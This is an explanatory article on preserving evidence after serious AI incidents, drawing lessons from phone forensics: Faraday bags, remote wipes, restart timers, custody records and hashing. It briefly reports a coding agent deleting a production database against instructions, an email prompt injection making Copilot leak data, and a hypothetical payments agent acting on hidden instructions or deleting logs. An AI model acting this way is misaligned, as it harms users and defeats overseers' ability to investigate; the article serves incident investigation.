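# Preserving evidence after a serious AI incident: what Faraday bags and digital forensics offer AI developers

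## What digital evidence is and what an AI incident leaves behind

Digital evidence is information in binary form that helps establish what happened. Police handle it routinely. An officer who seizes a phone may put it in a Faraday bag, a pouch of conductive fabric that blocks radio signals, so that nobody can erase the phone remotely. Each person who handles the phone afterwards signs for it. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now have a similar job. When an AI system does serious harm, somebody has to work out what it did and why, and most of the evidence is on rented computers, in files that engineers overwrite or that computers automatically delete on a schedule.

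The usual definition of digital evidence is legal. *Digital Evidence Preservation* (Guttman, White and Walraven, 2022), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes any binary information that can be useful in a criminal or other legal investigation. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) uses the term more broadly. It treats the data responders collect as evidence, in the sense of "grounds for belief or disbelief", even though most malware incidents never lead to a prosecution and responders may skip the formal custody paperwork. The broader sense suits an AI developer better, because the first people who need the evidence are usually its own engineers, who must decide whether the system is safe to keep running.

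The content of digital evidence usually matters more than the object that holds it. Examiners often receive only a copy, as Guttman and colleagues point out, and when the data come from a cloud service, it may be unclear where the original is physically stored. These conditions complicate the examination of a phone, but they are normal for a large AI system.

### What makes evidence usable

*Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) is a short set of rules for system administrators that specialists still cite. Under these rules, computer evidence should be admissible, authentic, complete, reliable and believable. Admissibility and believability depend largely on the court. The other three requirements apply to any investigation, including one that never leaves the company. The material must demonstrably belong to the incident, nobody may have altered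 it since, or at least not without leaving a trace, and it must show more than one side of the story.

Suppose an engineer notices a strange exchange between a customer and an AI system and pastes it into a chat message to a colleague. The message is a valuable tip but weak evidence, even if the text is accurate word for word. It has no request number to tie it to a particular event, anyone could have edited it along the way, and it leaves out the document the system read just before it answered.

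"Complete" can't be taken literally, because nobody captures everything. Brezinski and Killalea advise erring on the side of collecting too much. In practice, evidence is complete enough if investigators can use it to distinguish between the explanations still under consideration.

### Three ways to lose it

People destroy evidence on purpose. The owner of a seized phone may send a remote wipe, a command that erases the device over a network. Brezinski and Killalea warn that an intruder on a server can alter its shutdown scripts to delete traces, or leave a "deadman switch" that wipes the machine when it loses its network connection. At an AI company, an employee with administrator rights could also delete evidence. An AI system with permission to delete files can destroy records without any person intending it.

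Responders can accidentally destroy evidence while trying to help. *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its counterparts in four other countries, lists repairing affected systems too early as a common mistake, because the repair can erase data in memory. Restarting a system also erases this data, since memory holds it only while the power is on. Even careful collection can affect evidence. *Best Practices for Digital Evidence Collection* (version 2.0, draft, June 2025), from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), warns that collecting data from a running system can alter or even create evidence, and asks examiners to document that they collected it this way.

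Actions that destroy evidence are often sensible responses to an incident. Containment means stopping an incident from spreading or doing further damage, and an engineer who sees an AI system misbehaving will want to restart it, rewrite its instructions or go back to an earlier version. All of these can erase the state that investigators need to explain. NIST acknowledges that a strategy that favours a thorough investigation may delay the return to normal service.

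Evidence can also be lost through routine expiry. Companies automatically delete old records on a schedule because storage costs money and many records contain personal data. If the schedule is shorter than the time it takes to notice a problem, the records of how it began are gone before the investigation opens. CISA recommends keeping logs for at least a year for this reason. For a developer that discovers an incident late, routine expiry may well be the largest source of lost evidence.

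### How a hosted AI model works

A large language model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers it learned in training. Running the trained model to produce an answer is called inference. The software turns the incoming text into numbers, combines them with the weights, and produces the reply a small piece at a time.

Ordinary inference does not change a model's weights, and the same file serves every customer. The weights can help explain why the model tends to behave in some way, but they hold no record of what it did in a particular conversation. That record has to come from the systems around the model.

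Running a large AI model takes many machines. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes if each number occupies two bytes, more than a single processor can hold in its memory, so the developer splits the model across several processors and runs many copies side by side. Most developers rent at least some of these machines from a cloud provider. Software sends each request to whichever copy is free, starts machines when demand rises, and returns them when it falls, at which point the contents of their memory are lost.

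Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *FALC* that users of products such as ChatGPT or Claude are using a larger system with its own interface, input checks and output processing, even if they think they are talking directly to a model. Many such systems are now agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an AI agent as an AI that can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings, with little or no human oversight.

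Take an agent that pays a company's bills. A customer forwards an invoice and asks the agent to settle it. Roughly the following happens:

1. Software checks the message and adds the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions. One of them might forbid payments to a new supplier without approval.
2. A search program looks through a store of documents, finds the supplier's contract, say, and adds the relevant passages. This step is known as retrieval.
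3. The whole assembled text goes to one copy of the model, which generates some intermediate reasoning and then a tool call. A tool call is a structured request for another program to do something, in this case to send a payment order to the bank.
4. The other program checks whether the agent has permission, sends the order, and returns the result to the model as further text. The cycle repeats until the task is finished, and a filter may inspect the final reply before the customer sees it.

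Any of these steps can leave a record in a log, a file in which software records events and their times. The people who build the system choose which steps it logs. A developer might keep the customer's message and the final reply but not the retrieved passages, and then nobody can later check which parts of the contract the agent was given. A transcript stores the inputs, reasoning, outputs and tool use of a run together. A separate deployment record shows which version of the model was live at the time, with which instructions, settings and tools.

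Other traces exist for reasons unrelated to safety. Cloud providers keep usage and billing records, which Staeves and colleagues note may be the only evidence available when investigators cannot access the model itself. The bank also has a record of every payment. Such records are good evidence of what happened and when, but they rarely help explain why.

Running the request again often fails to reproduce what happened. The software usually picks among likely next words partly at random, so the same text can produce a different answer. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists other things that may have changed since the original run, including the document store, the state of the tools, the routing of requests and the model itself. A rerun shows what the system can do now, which is useful for testing an explanation, but it is a poor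 substitute for a record of the original run.

### What counts as a serious AI incident

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database during a freeze on changes, after repeated instructions not to touch anything. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events and vulnerabilities involving AI agents and related systems, classifies the Replit deletion as realised harm, because someone lost real data, and the Copilot leak as a demonstrated flaw, because nobody has documented harm to a customer.

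For the purposes of preserving evidence, a serious AI incident is an event like the Replit deletion, in which an AI system did something consequential that it should not have done and people outside the engineering team will want to know why. A demonstrated flaw can be just as alarming, but the researchers who found it can normally repeat their experiment. When harm has actually occurred, the original event can't be repeated, and investigators have only what the system recorded at the time.

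In 92 of the registry's records, the system failed without an attacker or anyone else provoking it, and in 87 of those cases the harm was real. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading such counts as failure rates, since the registry contains only what somebody chose to disclose. These cases do not fit the older security guidance very well. Much of CISA's advice assumes a hidden intruder who will cover their tracks if alarmed. Without an intruder, that concern mostly does not apply (unless the agent itself can reach the logs), and the main threats to the evidence are the developer's own repairs and deletion schedule.

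### Two meanings of "AI forensics"

People use the phrase "AI forensics" for two nearly opposite activities. One, which Staeves and colleagues call "AI for forensics", is the use of AI to help with ordinary forensic work, such as sorting seized images, classifying malware or spotting odd network traffic. According to *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), most research so far has been of this kind and treats the AI as a trusted assistant to the investigator.

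The other activity is the forensic investigation of AI systems themselves, which is what matters after an AI incident. *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (Baggili and Behzadan, 2019) gave the first working definition of it, as the investigation of failures in AI-enabled systems. Staeves and colleagues object that this leaves out cases in which nothing failed, such as when a criminal uses a chatbot that works as designed. The objection seems right for police work. It matters less to a developer whose own agent has done damage, although even then the word "failure" can prejudge what went wrong, since the agent may have faithfully followed a bad instruction.

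Dehghantanha and Homayoun draw the boundary differently. They define AI forensics as work done after an incident, with whatever access the investigator has, to produce findings that can survive an outside challenge. This separates it from everyday monitoring of a live system, though both rely on many of the same logs. Unlike an engineer debugging a system, who can stop once a fix works, an investigator must also show other people how they reached their conclusion and that the material behind it is sound.

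### An invented example: 45 days of unauthorised payments

In a hypothetical case, a developer serves a one-trillion-parameter model from the cloud and uses it to run a bill-paying agent like the one above. The agent makes unauthorised payments for 45 days before anyone notices. The developer deletes its request logs after 30 days and has updated the model twice since the first unauthorised payment.

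On the day of discovery, the logs for days 1 to 15 no longer exist. An investigator would most want those logs, because the first unauthorised payment is the best clue to what changed. Unless someone issues a legal hold, an instruction that suspends routine deletion, the system deletes another day of logs every day, and by day 75 none are left from the period.

The model was also updated twice during the 45 days, so the version running at discovery is the third. Tests on it may reveal little about the version that made the first payment. If the first update came before day 15, no request logs from the original version survive, and the developer will have to rely on the old weights and a deployment record of when each version went live, if it kept them.

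Several explanations are possible at this point. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. Their possible causes include corrupted training data, a false entry in the document store, hidden instructions in something the agent read, a model update, and a weak permission check on the payment tool. Each would leave evidence in a different place. Investigators would need the text the agent received to test for hidden instructions, and both the old and new weights to test for a faulty update. A weak permission check may be visible in the payment program's code without any AI records. Investigators can therefore still make progress if one kind of record is lost, but they may be unable to tell two of the explanations apart.

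In their case the outside regulator is worst placed because it has only transcripts and reported version names, and it learns too late that the provider has already changed the model. The developer in the payments example is in a much better position. It controls the weights, instructions, document store and logs, and can copy them without anyone's permission. But it lacks time, since one third of its request logs had expired before it knew there was anything to investigate.

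## How Faraday bags protect a seized phone, and when they fail

Police who seize a phone also have little time to preserve its data. Somebody may erase the phone over the network, new messages may overwrite old ones, and the phone's software deletes some records after a week or a month. A Faraday bag can block commands and messages that arrive by radio, but it doesn't affect what the phone does by itself. Since 2024, phone makers have added features that make this limit much more serious.

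### Remote wipes in police custody

Remote wiping lets people protect their data after a theft, but it also works on a phone in an evidence store. In *Devices being remotely wiped in police custody* (2014), BBC News reported that Dorset police had six cases of seized devices being wiped within a year. Cambridgeshire, Derbyshire, Durham and Nottingham police each reported one. Dorset police did not know how it was done. The Derbyshire phone was part of a romance fraud investigation, which still ended in a conviction.

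Cleveland police also had a phone that was wiped, but could not tell whether this happened before or after they seized it. Their spokeswoman said they didn't know whether the wipe had damaged the investigation, because they didn't know what had been on the phone.

Ten confirmed wipes across five forces is not many, but it shows that the threat is real. The cases are much less useful for estimating how often wipes happen, because a force that keeps no record of them would have none to report. The BBC's report also does not mention whether any of the phones were in shielded bags.

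### From discovery to the laboratory

The current standard for handling a seized phone is SWGDE's *Best Practices for Mobile Device Evidence Collection & Preservation Handling and Acquisition* (version 2.0, August 2025). An officer who follows it photographs the phone where it lies and notes whether it is on, whether it is locked, what time it shows and which networks it has joined. The officer keeps these notes with the custody record, and wears gloves because the phone may carry fingerprints or DNA.

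If the phone is off, it should stay off. SWGDE advises against even connecting a charger, because some phones start up when they receive power, and every start can change what an examiner can recover. The phone should still go into a shield, because some iPhones keep sending location signals after their owners switch them off, as Blaze notes in *Testing Phone-Sized Faraday Bags*, an undated report of laboratory measurements.

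If a seized phone is on, investigators leave it on, because turning it off would make its encrypted data harder to read. A phone encrypts its owner's data and keeps the keys in a protected chip. When the owner first enters the passcode after a start, the chip releases the keys, and many of them remain available until the next restart, even when the screen is locked. Examiners call this state "after first unlock" (AFU), and they call the state between a start and the first passcode entry "before first unlock" (BFU). *Reverse Engineering iOS 18 Inactivity Reboot* (naehrdine, 2024), a post on a security researcher's blog, explains that an iPhone nobody has unlocked since it started can receive a call but can't show the caller's name, because the contact list is still encrypted.

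Forensic tools that exploit security flaws can often copy a great deal from a locked phone in the AFU state without the passcode, though usually much less after a restart. Switching the phone off would stop a remote wipe, but it could also put most of the evidence out of reach. Older guidance, issued by SWGDE in 2011, was to switch off any phone that examiners could not process immediately and take out the battery, according to *A forensic examination of several mobile device Faraday bags & materials* (Lennox-Steele and Nisbet, 2016).

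An unlocked phone gives examiners the best chance of a complete copy, so the officer tries to stop it from locking. The officer can set the longest possible screen timeout and touch the screen occasionally, or attach a device that imitates a user's movements. Some phones stay unlocked only while somebody is carrying them, or while they are near a paired watch or in a place the owner has marked as trusted. Putting such a phone down, or taking it out of the owner's house, may lock it.

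The officer then has to cut the radio links. Airplane mode costs nothing and doesn't strain the battery, but SWGDE describes it as the historical method because newer phones may leave Bluetooth and Wi-Fi on in airplane mode or disconnect them only for a while. The officer has to check each connection by hand, and some locked phones require the passcode to turn on airplane mode.

A bag works on any model, and the officer doesn't need to know the phone's menus. Whiffin, who works for the extraction-tool maker Cellebrite, ranks it first for that reason in *Isolating Devices to Preserve Evidence*. Removing the SIM card ranks lower because it leaves Wi-Fi working and causes some phones to lock. An American brochure from 2016, the National Domestic Communications Assistance Center's *Best Practices for the Collection / Seizure of Mobile Devices for Investigators*, puts airplane mode first and recommends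 a bag or a double layer of foil only if the officer can't turn that mode on.

For a locked phone with an unknown passcode, the Virginia Department of Forensic Science's *How should mobile devices be handled to prevent loss of evidence (data)?* calls for both airplane mode and a shielded enclosure. This seems the best choice where the phone allows it, because a small leak in the bag matters less if the phone's radios are off, and the bag still shields any radio that airplane mode leaves on. Whiffin advises officers to write down what they tried, including failed attempts. Otherwise, an examiner who later finds that somebody opened the settings may think another user did it.

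Next, the phone needs power for the journey. SWGDE recommends a steady supply but advises against running a cable through the shield, so in practice a battery pack goes into the bag with the phone. A shielded box with a filtered charging port is a more expensive alternative.

The phone has to stay shielded when examiners take it out of the bag at the laboratory. *A Field Test of Mobile Phone Shielding Devices* (Katz, 2010), a master's thesis at Purdue University, explains that the network holds messages and commands for a phone it can't reach and delivers them when the phone reconnects. A wipe command sent on Monday could therefore take effect on Wednesday, when an examiner opens the bag at an ordinary desk. Examiners avoid this by opening the bag in a shielded room or box. If the room has a lobby, they open only one of the lobby's two doors at a time.

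Copying should start immediately. For an unlocked phone with a known passcode, SWGDE's order begins with an AFU (after first unlock) extraction, if a tool exists for that phone model. Next are the working memory, if the case needs it, then the device logs, and then the full file system.

### How the fabric weakens a signal

A radio wave is a changing electric and magnetic field. When it hits metal, it pushes electrons back and forth, and their movement creates a field that largely cancels the wave on the far side. The metal reflects most of the wave's energy and turns some of the rest into heat. Faraday bags use fabric with metal woven into it or plated onto it. The holes in the fabric let little of the signal through if they are much smaller than the wavelength, which is about 30 centimetres at 1 gigahertz (GHz) and 5 centimetres at 6 GHz. Most phone signals have frequencies in or near that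 range.

A long, thin gap in a Faraday bag lets through more signal than many tiny holes with the same total area. A slit about half a wavelength long can pick up the signal outside and radiate it again inside. At 6 GHz, half a wavelength is 2.5 centimetres, so the gap left by a badly folded flap is long enough.

No bag blocks a signal completely. Engineers measure how much it weakens the signal, known as its attenuation, in decibels (dB):

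attenuation = 10 × log₁₀ (power without the bag ÷ power inside the bag)

Each 10 dB of attenuation cuts the power to a tenth, and about 3 dB cuts it in half. Signal strength is usually given in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt, so the strength inside the bag is the strength outside minus the attenuation.

Suppose a phone receives a good signal of −70 dBm, or one ten-millionth of a milliwatt. An intact bag with 80 dB of attenuation reduces it to −150 dBm. At room temperature, thermal noise in a 200-kilohertz channel, the width that older GSM networks use, is about −121 dBm. The signal inside the bag is then about 800 times weaker than the noise, far too weak to use.

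If the flap is not quite shut, the bag might weaken the signal by only 40 dB. The signal inside is then −110 dBm, which is still above the noise, so the phone may connect. The bag is still blocking 99.99% of the signal's power, so a high percentage on a label is a poor guide to whether a phone can receive a wipe command.

Whether the phone connects also depends on its distance from the tower. Over open ground, the signal loss between them in decibels is roughly 32.4 + 20 log₁₀(R) + 20 log₁₀(f), with the distance R in kilometres and the frequency f in megahertz. If a police car carrying the phone drives from 5 kilometres to 500 metres from the tower, the distance falls to a tenth and the signal gains 20 dB. The phone would now receive −50 dBm outside a bag. The leaking bag reduces this to −90 dBm, enough for an ordinary connection, and the intact one to −130 dBm, still below the noise. A phone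 in a leaking bag can therefore be disconnected at the scene and reconnect on the way to the station.

### Measured tests of bags and foil

Katz tested this in the field with six commercial shields and 12 phones from three American networks. At each of five distances, from the base of a network's tower to 500 feet (about 150 metres) away, Katz put a phone into a shield and tried to reach it with voice calls, text messages and picture messages. Katz tried immediately and then every 15 seconds for a minute, because a phone that loses its network raises its transmission power to find it again. A call or message got through in about 53% of roughly 5,100 tests.

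| Shield in Katz's test | Share of calls and messages that got through |
|---|---|
| Ramsey STE3600 (rigid chest) | 2 text messages in 850 tests |
| Ramsey STP1100 (bag with two layers) | 15% |
| eDEC Black Hole (bag with window) | 54% |
| Paraben StrongHold (bag) | 67% |
| LessEMF silver mesh (one layer) | 91% |
| MWT Wireless Isolation Bag | 91% |

The mesh and the MWT bag isolated only one of the 12 phones. The chest's result was excellent, but Katz left out some phones that could not complete the full series, and a few of those received calls inside the chest. Text messages got through most often, in 57% of attempts, probably because a short message can get through on a worse connection than a voice call needs.

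The shields generally worked better farther from the towers. The Black Hole bag failed in 79% of tests at the base of the towers and 24% at 500 feet. But several shields did worse at 200 feet than at 100, which Katz attributes to the antennas' uneven radiation pattern.

The test was harsh because few seizures happen next to a tower, so 53% should not be read as the failure rate of bags in ordinary use. But one of the towers stood beside an interstate highway, and any phone carried along that road would have come within 500 feet of it. The phones and shields are also old now. Katz could not measure the power of the towers, so the results can't be converted into decibels.

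Lennox-Steele and Nisbet tested six phones in five bags, kitchen foil and a tin. They called each phone over the mobile network and, if it had Wi-Fi, through an internet calling app, at 30-second intervals for two minutes. One bag blocked every call. The other four each failed with at least one phone, and putting one bag inside another of the same make did not fully solve the problem. One of these four blocked mobile calls to a Samsung Galaxy S7 but not to a Galaxy S3 or S5, so a successful test with one phone model is weak evidence that a bag will work with another. Foil blocked all the mobile network calls but let some of the Wi-Fi calls through.

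The bag that blocked everything in 2016 was the eDEC Black Hole, which had failed more than half of Katz's earlier tests. The maker may have improved it in between. Outside signal strength also likely contributed to the difference, since Katz deliberately worked close to towers, while Lennox-Steele and Nisbet did not use distance from a tower as a variable. Neither experiment measured the bag's shielding separately from the strength of the outside signal.

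Blaze tested pouches by putting a small transmitter in each one and measuring how much of the signal reached a receiver 30 centimetres away. The whole setup sat inside a larger shielded box to keep out interference. At six frequencies from 1 to 6 GHz, three commercial pouches reduced the signal by 67 to 111 dB. The weakest readings came from a windowed eDEC pouch, which reduced it by over 100 dB up to 3 GHz but only 67 dB at 6 GHz. Blaze suspects that the signal escaped through small gaps in the pouch's Velcro closure, which would fit the rule that short wavelengths get through short slits. A biscuit tin reduced the signal by 29 to 44 dB, and antistatic bags, which look similar to Faraday bags, reduced it by less than 9 dB.

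Foil was unusually inconsistent. Careful wrapping with double-folded seams sometimes gave 90 dB of attenuation, but the same technique gave 50 dB the next time with no visible difference. Nobody can check a foil parcel without breaking its seal. The Virginia laboratory's precautions therefore seem about right. It asks for five layers of heavy-duty foil or ten of standard foil, plus a shielded bag around the foil unless someone has removed the battery or confirmed that the radios are off.

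Blaze considers 80 or 90 dB plenty, except within a few feet of a tower's antenna. The readings are accurate only to about 10 dB, and they don't cover the frequencies above 20 GHz that some 5G networks use. SWGDE asks laboratories to test their shields regularly. Calling the phone to see if it rings reveals little about how the bag would perform nearer a tower. Blaze suggests putting an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in the bag and checking whether an iPhone next to the bag can make the AirTag play a sound.

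### Failures in use

Even a good bag works only if it is closed properly. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Signals Defense With Faraday Bags & Flipper Zero* describes a small informal test in which a bag blocked Wi-Fi and phone calls, but Bluetooth audio played well while the bag was partly open. Bags also wear out at the folds, and a tear in the metal layer may be hard to see from outside.

A charging cable run into a Faraday bag can completely defeat the bag's shielding. The part of the cable outside the bag acts as an antenna, picking up radio signals and carrying them through the opening to the phone. Katz and the 2016 brochure both warn against this, except for enclosures with a filtered or shielded power line. Officers can easily make this mistake because they are also advised to keep the phone charged.

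The bag also makes charging more urgent, because a phone without a network keeps searching for one and drains its battery. If the battery runs out, the phone goes back to the before-first-unlock state, and the evidence becomes harder to reach. Airplane mode reduces this drain, which is another reason to use it inside a bag.

Katz noticed that conductive fabric pressed against a touchscreen can register as a touch. Several shields set off buttons at random, and in a couple of cases the phone dialled out. Fabric in direct contact with a phone may also act as an extra antenna. The Virginia laboratory's packing instructions start with an antistatic layer, for which it suggests a paper envelope. This layer also keeps the metal off the screen.

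In principle, isolating a device could even cause it to destroy its data. In 2014 the company SecureDrives told the BBC that it would soon release a hard drive that would destroy itself if it lost contact with mobile networks for long enough. Few suspects were likely to own one, because it would cost more than £1,000. Ordinary phones now have a milder safeguard.

### Timers that run on in the bag

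*Police Freak Out at iPhones Mysteriously Rebooting Themselves, Locking Cops Out* (404 Media, November 2024) described a warning circulating among American police that iPhones in secure storage were restarting and dropping out of the AFU state. The officials behind the warning, apparently from Detroit, guessed that iPhones running the new iOS 18 were signalling nearby iPhones to restart. *iPhones in a law enforcement forensics lab mysteriously rebooted* (Paganini, 2024) reports that some of the affected phones were in airplane mode and at least one was in a Faraday box.

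The actual mechanism is simpler: a timer restarts the phone three days after its last unlock. naehrdine filmed a locked iPhone, which restarted after exactly 72 hours even though it was connected to Wi-Fi the whole time. Taking the software apart showed that the Secure Enclave, the protected chip that holds the keys, keeps track of the last unlock. After three days it notifies the main system, which closes all programs and restarts. If the phone is still running when it should have restarted, the system is designed to crash.

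The timer doesn't depend on radio signals, so even a perfect Faraday bag won't stop it. Charging the phone doesn't stop it either, according to *Understanding the security impacts of iOS 18's inactivity reboot* by Magnet Forensics, another maker of extraction tools. naehrdine concludes that sending the phone a false time over the network probably wouldn't help. To hold off the restart, an examiner has to run code at the deepest level of the phone's operating system before the three days are up.

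The restart locks the encryption keys again but deletes nothing, and anyone with the passcode can unlock them. This is a minor nuisance with a victim's phone whose passcode is known, but it may prevent the police from getting the messages on a suspect's locked phone.

Police often have less than 72 hours, because that period starts at the last unlock and they may seize the phone a day later. Gamette (2025), the director of the Idaho State Police laboratories, warned officers of this in *Apple iOS 18 (released 9/16/2024) New Security "Inactivity Reboot" Feature*. The first versions of iOS 18 restarted a phone after seven days without an unlock, and version 18.1 cut this to 72 hours. Without the passcode or special tools, an officer can't tell which version a phone runs or when its owner last unlocked it. A phone last used on Friday evening could restart on Monday evening, and most of that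 time falls on the weekend.

Gamette told officers that Android phones were unaffected, but that changed within months. Android Authority reported that Google Play services version 25.14 would restart phones that stay locked for three consecutive days. GrapheneOS, a security-focused system for Google's Pixel phones, restarts after 18 hours by default, and the owner can reduce this to ten minutes. Hyde, the founder of the forensics company Hexordia, gives these figures in *Data Preservation on Mobile Devices*, along with other timers that a bag can't stop. iPhones and GrapheneOS phones disable data connections through the charging port if nobody has unlocked them recently, which blocks many extraction tools. An Android app called Wasted can factory-reset a phone if the owner doesn't unlock it within a set period.

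A phone in a Faraday bag also keeps deleting old records on its usual schedule, much as the developer's request logs expired in the payments example. Phones keep some location records, call histories and deleted photographs for only 7 or 30 days, and overwrite some system logs within hours or days.

### Why examiners now copy first

Hyde calls it obsolete to bag a phone and copy its data later in the laboratory. SWGDE's *Position on Timely Preservation via Digital Acquisition* (2025) likewise recommends that examiners copy the data while they still can, because isolation alone cannot stop automatic processes on the phone. On this view, copying the data is a way of preserving the evidence, and the bag protects the phone only until someone can make the copy.

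A bag reduces the risk of a remote wipe, which is uncommon as far as anyone knows, but many current phones are certain to restart if nobody unlocks them in time. In response, Idaho's laboratory moves iPhones up the queue if officers flag them, and naehrdine reports that some tool companies say they can arrange extraction within 24 hours.

Working quickly has risks, though. A phone can't be copied as passively as a hard disk, because the examiner has to communicate with it while it runs and may have to install software on it. That leaves traces, and two copies of the same phone may have different hashes even if nobody made a mistake. An examiner in a hurry is also more likely to mishandle a cable or enter a wrong passcode, and some phones erase themselves after too many wrong guesses. For some models no working tool exists yet, so the examiner can only keep the phone powered and isolated and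 hope that one becomes available before the restart.

The larger obstacle is that jurisdictions disagree on whether copying a phone already counts as a search, as Hyde notes. Police can usually seize a phone before they have a warrant to search it. SWGDE draws on American cases to argue that copying need not count as a search. In one New Jersey case, a detective without a warrant read the numbers off a seized pager because new messages would have overwritten them, and the court accepted this. In another, police could take a rubbish bag on reasonable suspicion but needed a warrant to look inside. SWGDE compares an unread copy of a phone to the unopened bag.

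The comparison is reasonable if the copy stays unread. Some extraction tools display messages and pictures while they work, and SWGDE wants tools to offer an option not to display them. A phone also holds far more than a pager, so a court could accept the urgency and still object to copying everything. Gamette is more cautious and advises officers in Idaho to apply for the warrant as early as possible and to ask the local prosecutor whether the restart timer justifies going ahead without one.

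## How investigators show that evidence has not been changed

Years after investigators collect a phone, a defence lawyer may ask how anyone knows that the messages in the court file are the ones that were on it. A regulator could ask an AI developer the same question about its logs. Investigators answer with a written record of who has held the evidence, and with hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the data. Changing even a single bit of the data changes the hash.

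### The custody record

The chain of custody is the written account of an item of evidence. It runs from when somebody recognises and collects the item until someone returns it to its owner or destroys it. A 2025 NIST guide to evidence management sets out the minimum contents. The table's last column shows how a developer might fill in the record for the invented payments case, in which only the logs for days 16 to 45 survived.

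| Field | Minimum contents | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| What | Unique identifier, case number, number and type of items, short description | Item 3, case 12: one hard drive with request logs for days 16 to 45 |
| Who | The person who collected the item, and everyone who transferred or received it | Collected by A. Shah, security engineer; received by L. Brandt, legal department |
| When | Date and time of collection, of each transfer, and of each opening and closing of the package | Collected on day 45 at 14:10 UTC; handed over at 16:30 UTC |
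| Where | Place of collection and exact place of storage | Exported from the log store; kept in safe 2, shelf B |
| Why | Reason for holding the item | Unauthorised payments by the bill-paying agent |

SWGDE wants people to make these entries at the time, because a record written from memory a week later is much easier to challenge. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Computer Forensic Acquisition* also asks for the purpose of each transfer. In a NIST survey of evidence handlers, 96% recorded an item's movements but only 66% recorded the reasons. Without a reason, the record might show that a drive left the safe on Tuesday night, but not whether it went to an examiner or to someone who had no legitimate need for it.

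Anything an examiner takes from an item needs its own record, so a single day's log copied from the drive would get a new entry. The record also needs protection against anyone changing earlier entries unnoticed. NIST accepts a spreadsheet if it tracks every change.

### The sealed original and the working copy

The collector puts the drive in a package and uses strong tape to keep the contents in. The collector then covers the flap with a strip of fragile tape that tears when anyone opens the package, and signs and dates the strip so that the writing runs onto the package. A replacement strip would not match the writing left on the package.

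A sealed drive still ages. Guttman and colleagues warn that a solid-state drive may lose data after less than a year without power. For long-term storage, they accept magnetic tape, which should stay readable for about 20 years.

Before the original goes into storage, an examiner copies it. Plugging a drive into an ordinary computer can change it, because operating systems write to drives automatically. The examiner therefore connects it through a write blocker, a device or program that lets the computer read the drive but not write to it. The forensic copy, or image, reproduces the drive bit for bit, including deleted files that its owner can no longer see. The State Crime Laboratory's *Technical Procedure for Evidence Acquisition in Computer Forensic Examinations* (2019) also provides for control media, storage devices with a known hash that a laboratory can copy to check that its equipment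 works.

The copying software computes one hash from the data as it reads the drive and another from the finished copy. If the hashes match, the copy contains exactly what the software read. The examiner stores this copy and makes a second one to work on. If a search tool damages the working copy, the examiner replaces it with a new one made from the stored copy.

Guttman and colleagues argue that the traditional legal preference for an original over a copy doesn't apply to digital evidence, because a copy with a matching hash is identical to the original.

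This procedure works best with a drive that investigators can unplug. No write blocker exists for a phone, and copying the memory of a running server causes a problem that SWGDE calls smear. The server keeps changing its memory during the copying, so the copy mixes data from different moments. The copy's hash is still valid, even though the server was never in exactly the state that the copy shows.

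### What a matching hash proves

A hash function takes a file of any size and produces a value of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the functions in NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The SHA-256 hash of the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba. The hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3, although the two words differ by only one bit in the usual text encoding. According to NIST, nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given hash from these functions, or two different files with the same hash.

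Some older functions, such as MD5 and SHA-1, no longer meet that standard. A forger can prepare two versions of a file that share a hash, submit one, and later swap it for the other. The forger has to create both versions before anyone computes the first hash, so this method is of little use for altering a file that police have already hashed. Guttman and colleagues still accept the older functions where necessary, but prefer newer ones. SWGDE recommends using more than one function, because a forger would then need two files that match under all of them.

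A matching hash proves that two sets of data are the same, but it is no evidence that the data was accurate or complete when first hashed. Suppose an employee deletes three embarrassing lines from a log on Monday, and an investigator collects and hashes the log on Tuesday. Every later check will succeed even though the three lines are missing. An honest copy can also be incomplete, because copying software may be unable to read damaged or hidden parts of a drive, and the hashes will still match.

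Guttman and colleagues advise investigators to hash evidence as close to the time of collection as possible. When records come from another company, SWGDE asks investigators to hash them on arrival and keep a local copy, since a cloud provider's download link may soon expire.

Hashes can also fail to match for innocent reasons. If one bit flips on an ageing disk, the new hash will look nothing like the old one, so the examiner can't tell from the hashes alone whether the change is a tiny fault or a complete forgery. The simplest remedy is a backup copy that still matches. Investigators can also divide a file into blocks and hash each one separately, which is especially useful for files as large as a model's weights. If they divide a one-terabyte copy into one-megabyte blocks, a flipped bit casts doubt on only one block in a million. If there are no backups or block hashes, Guttman and colleagues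 leave the examiner to judge from the custody record and the security of the storage whether the change was accidental.

### Signatures, timestamps and outside witnesses

Someone who alters a file can also compute a new hash for it. If they can reach the place where the old hash is stored, they can replace it, and the evidence will appear untouched. Guttman and colleagues want the hash kept beyond the control of anyone with access to the evidence. It could be stored on a separate computer, on a printed sheet in another department's safe, or in an email to someone outside the organization.

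Police forces often keep the evidence store and the forensic laboratory in separate units, but at an AI company the same few administrators may control the logs, the storage and the database of hashes. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that administrators can tamper with any hash registry stored on a single system.

A digital signature ties a file's hash to whoever signed it. The signer has two related keys, a private one kept secret and a public one that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. If the file has changed, the check fails, and nobody can produce a valid signature for the new version without the private key.

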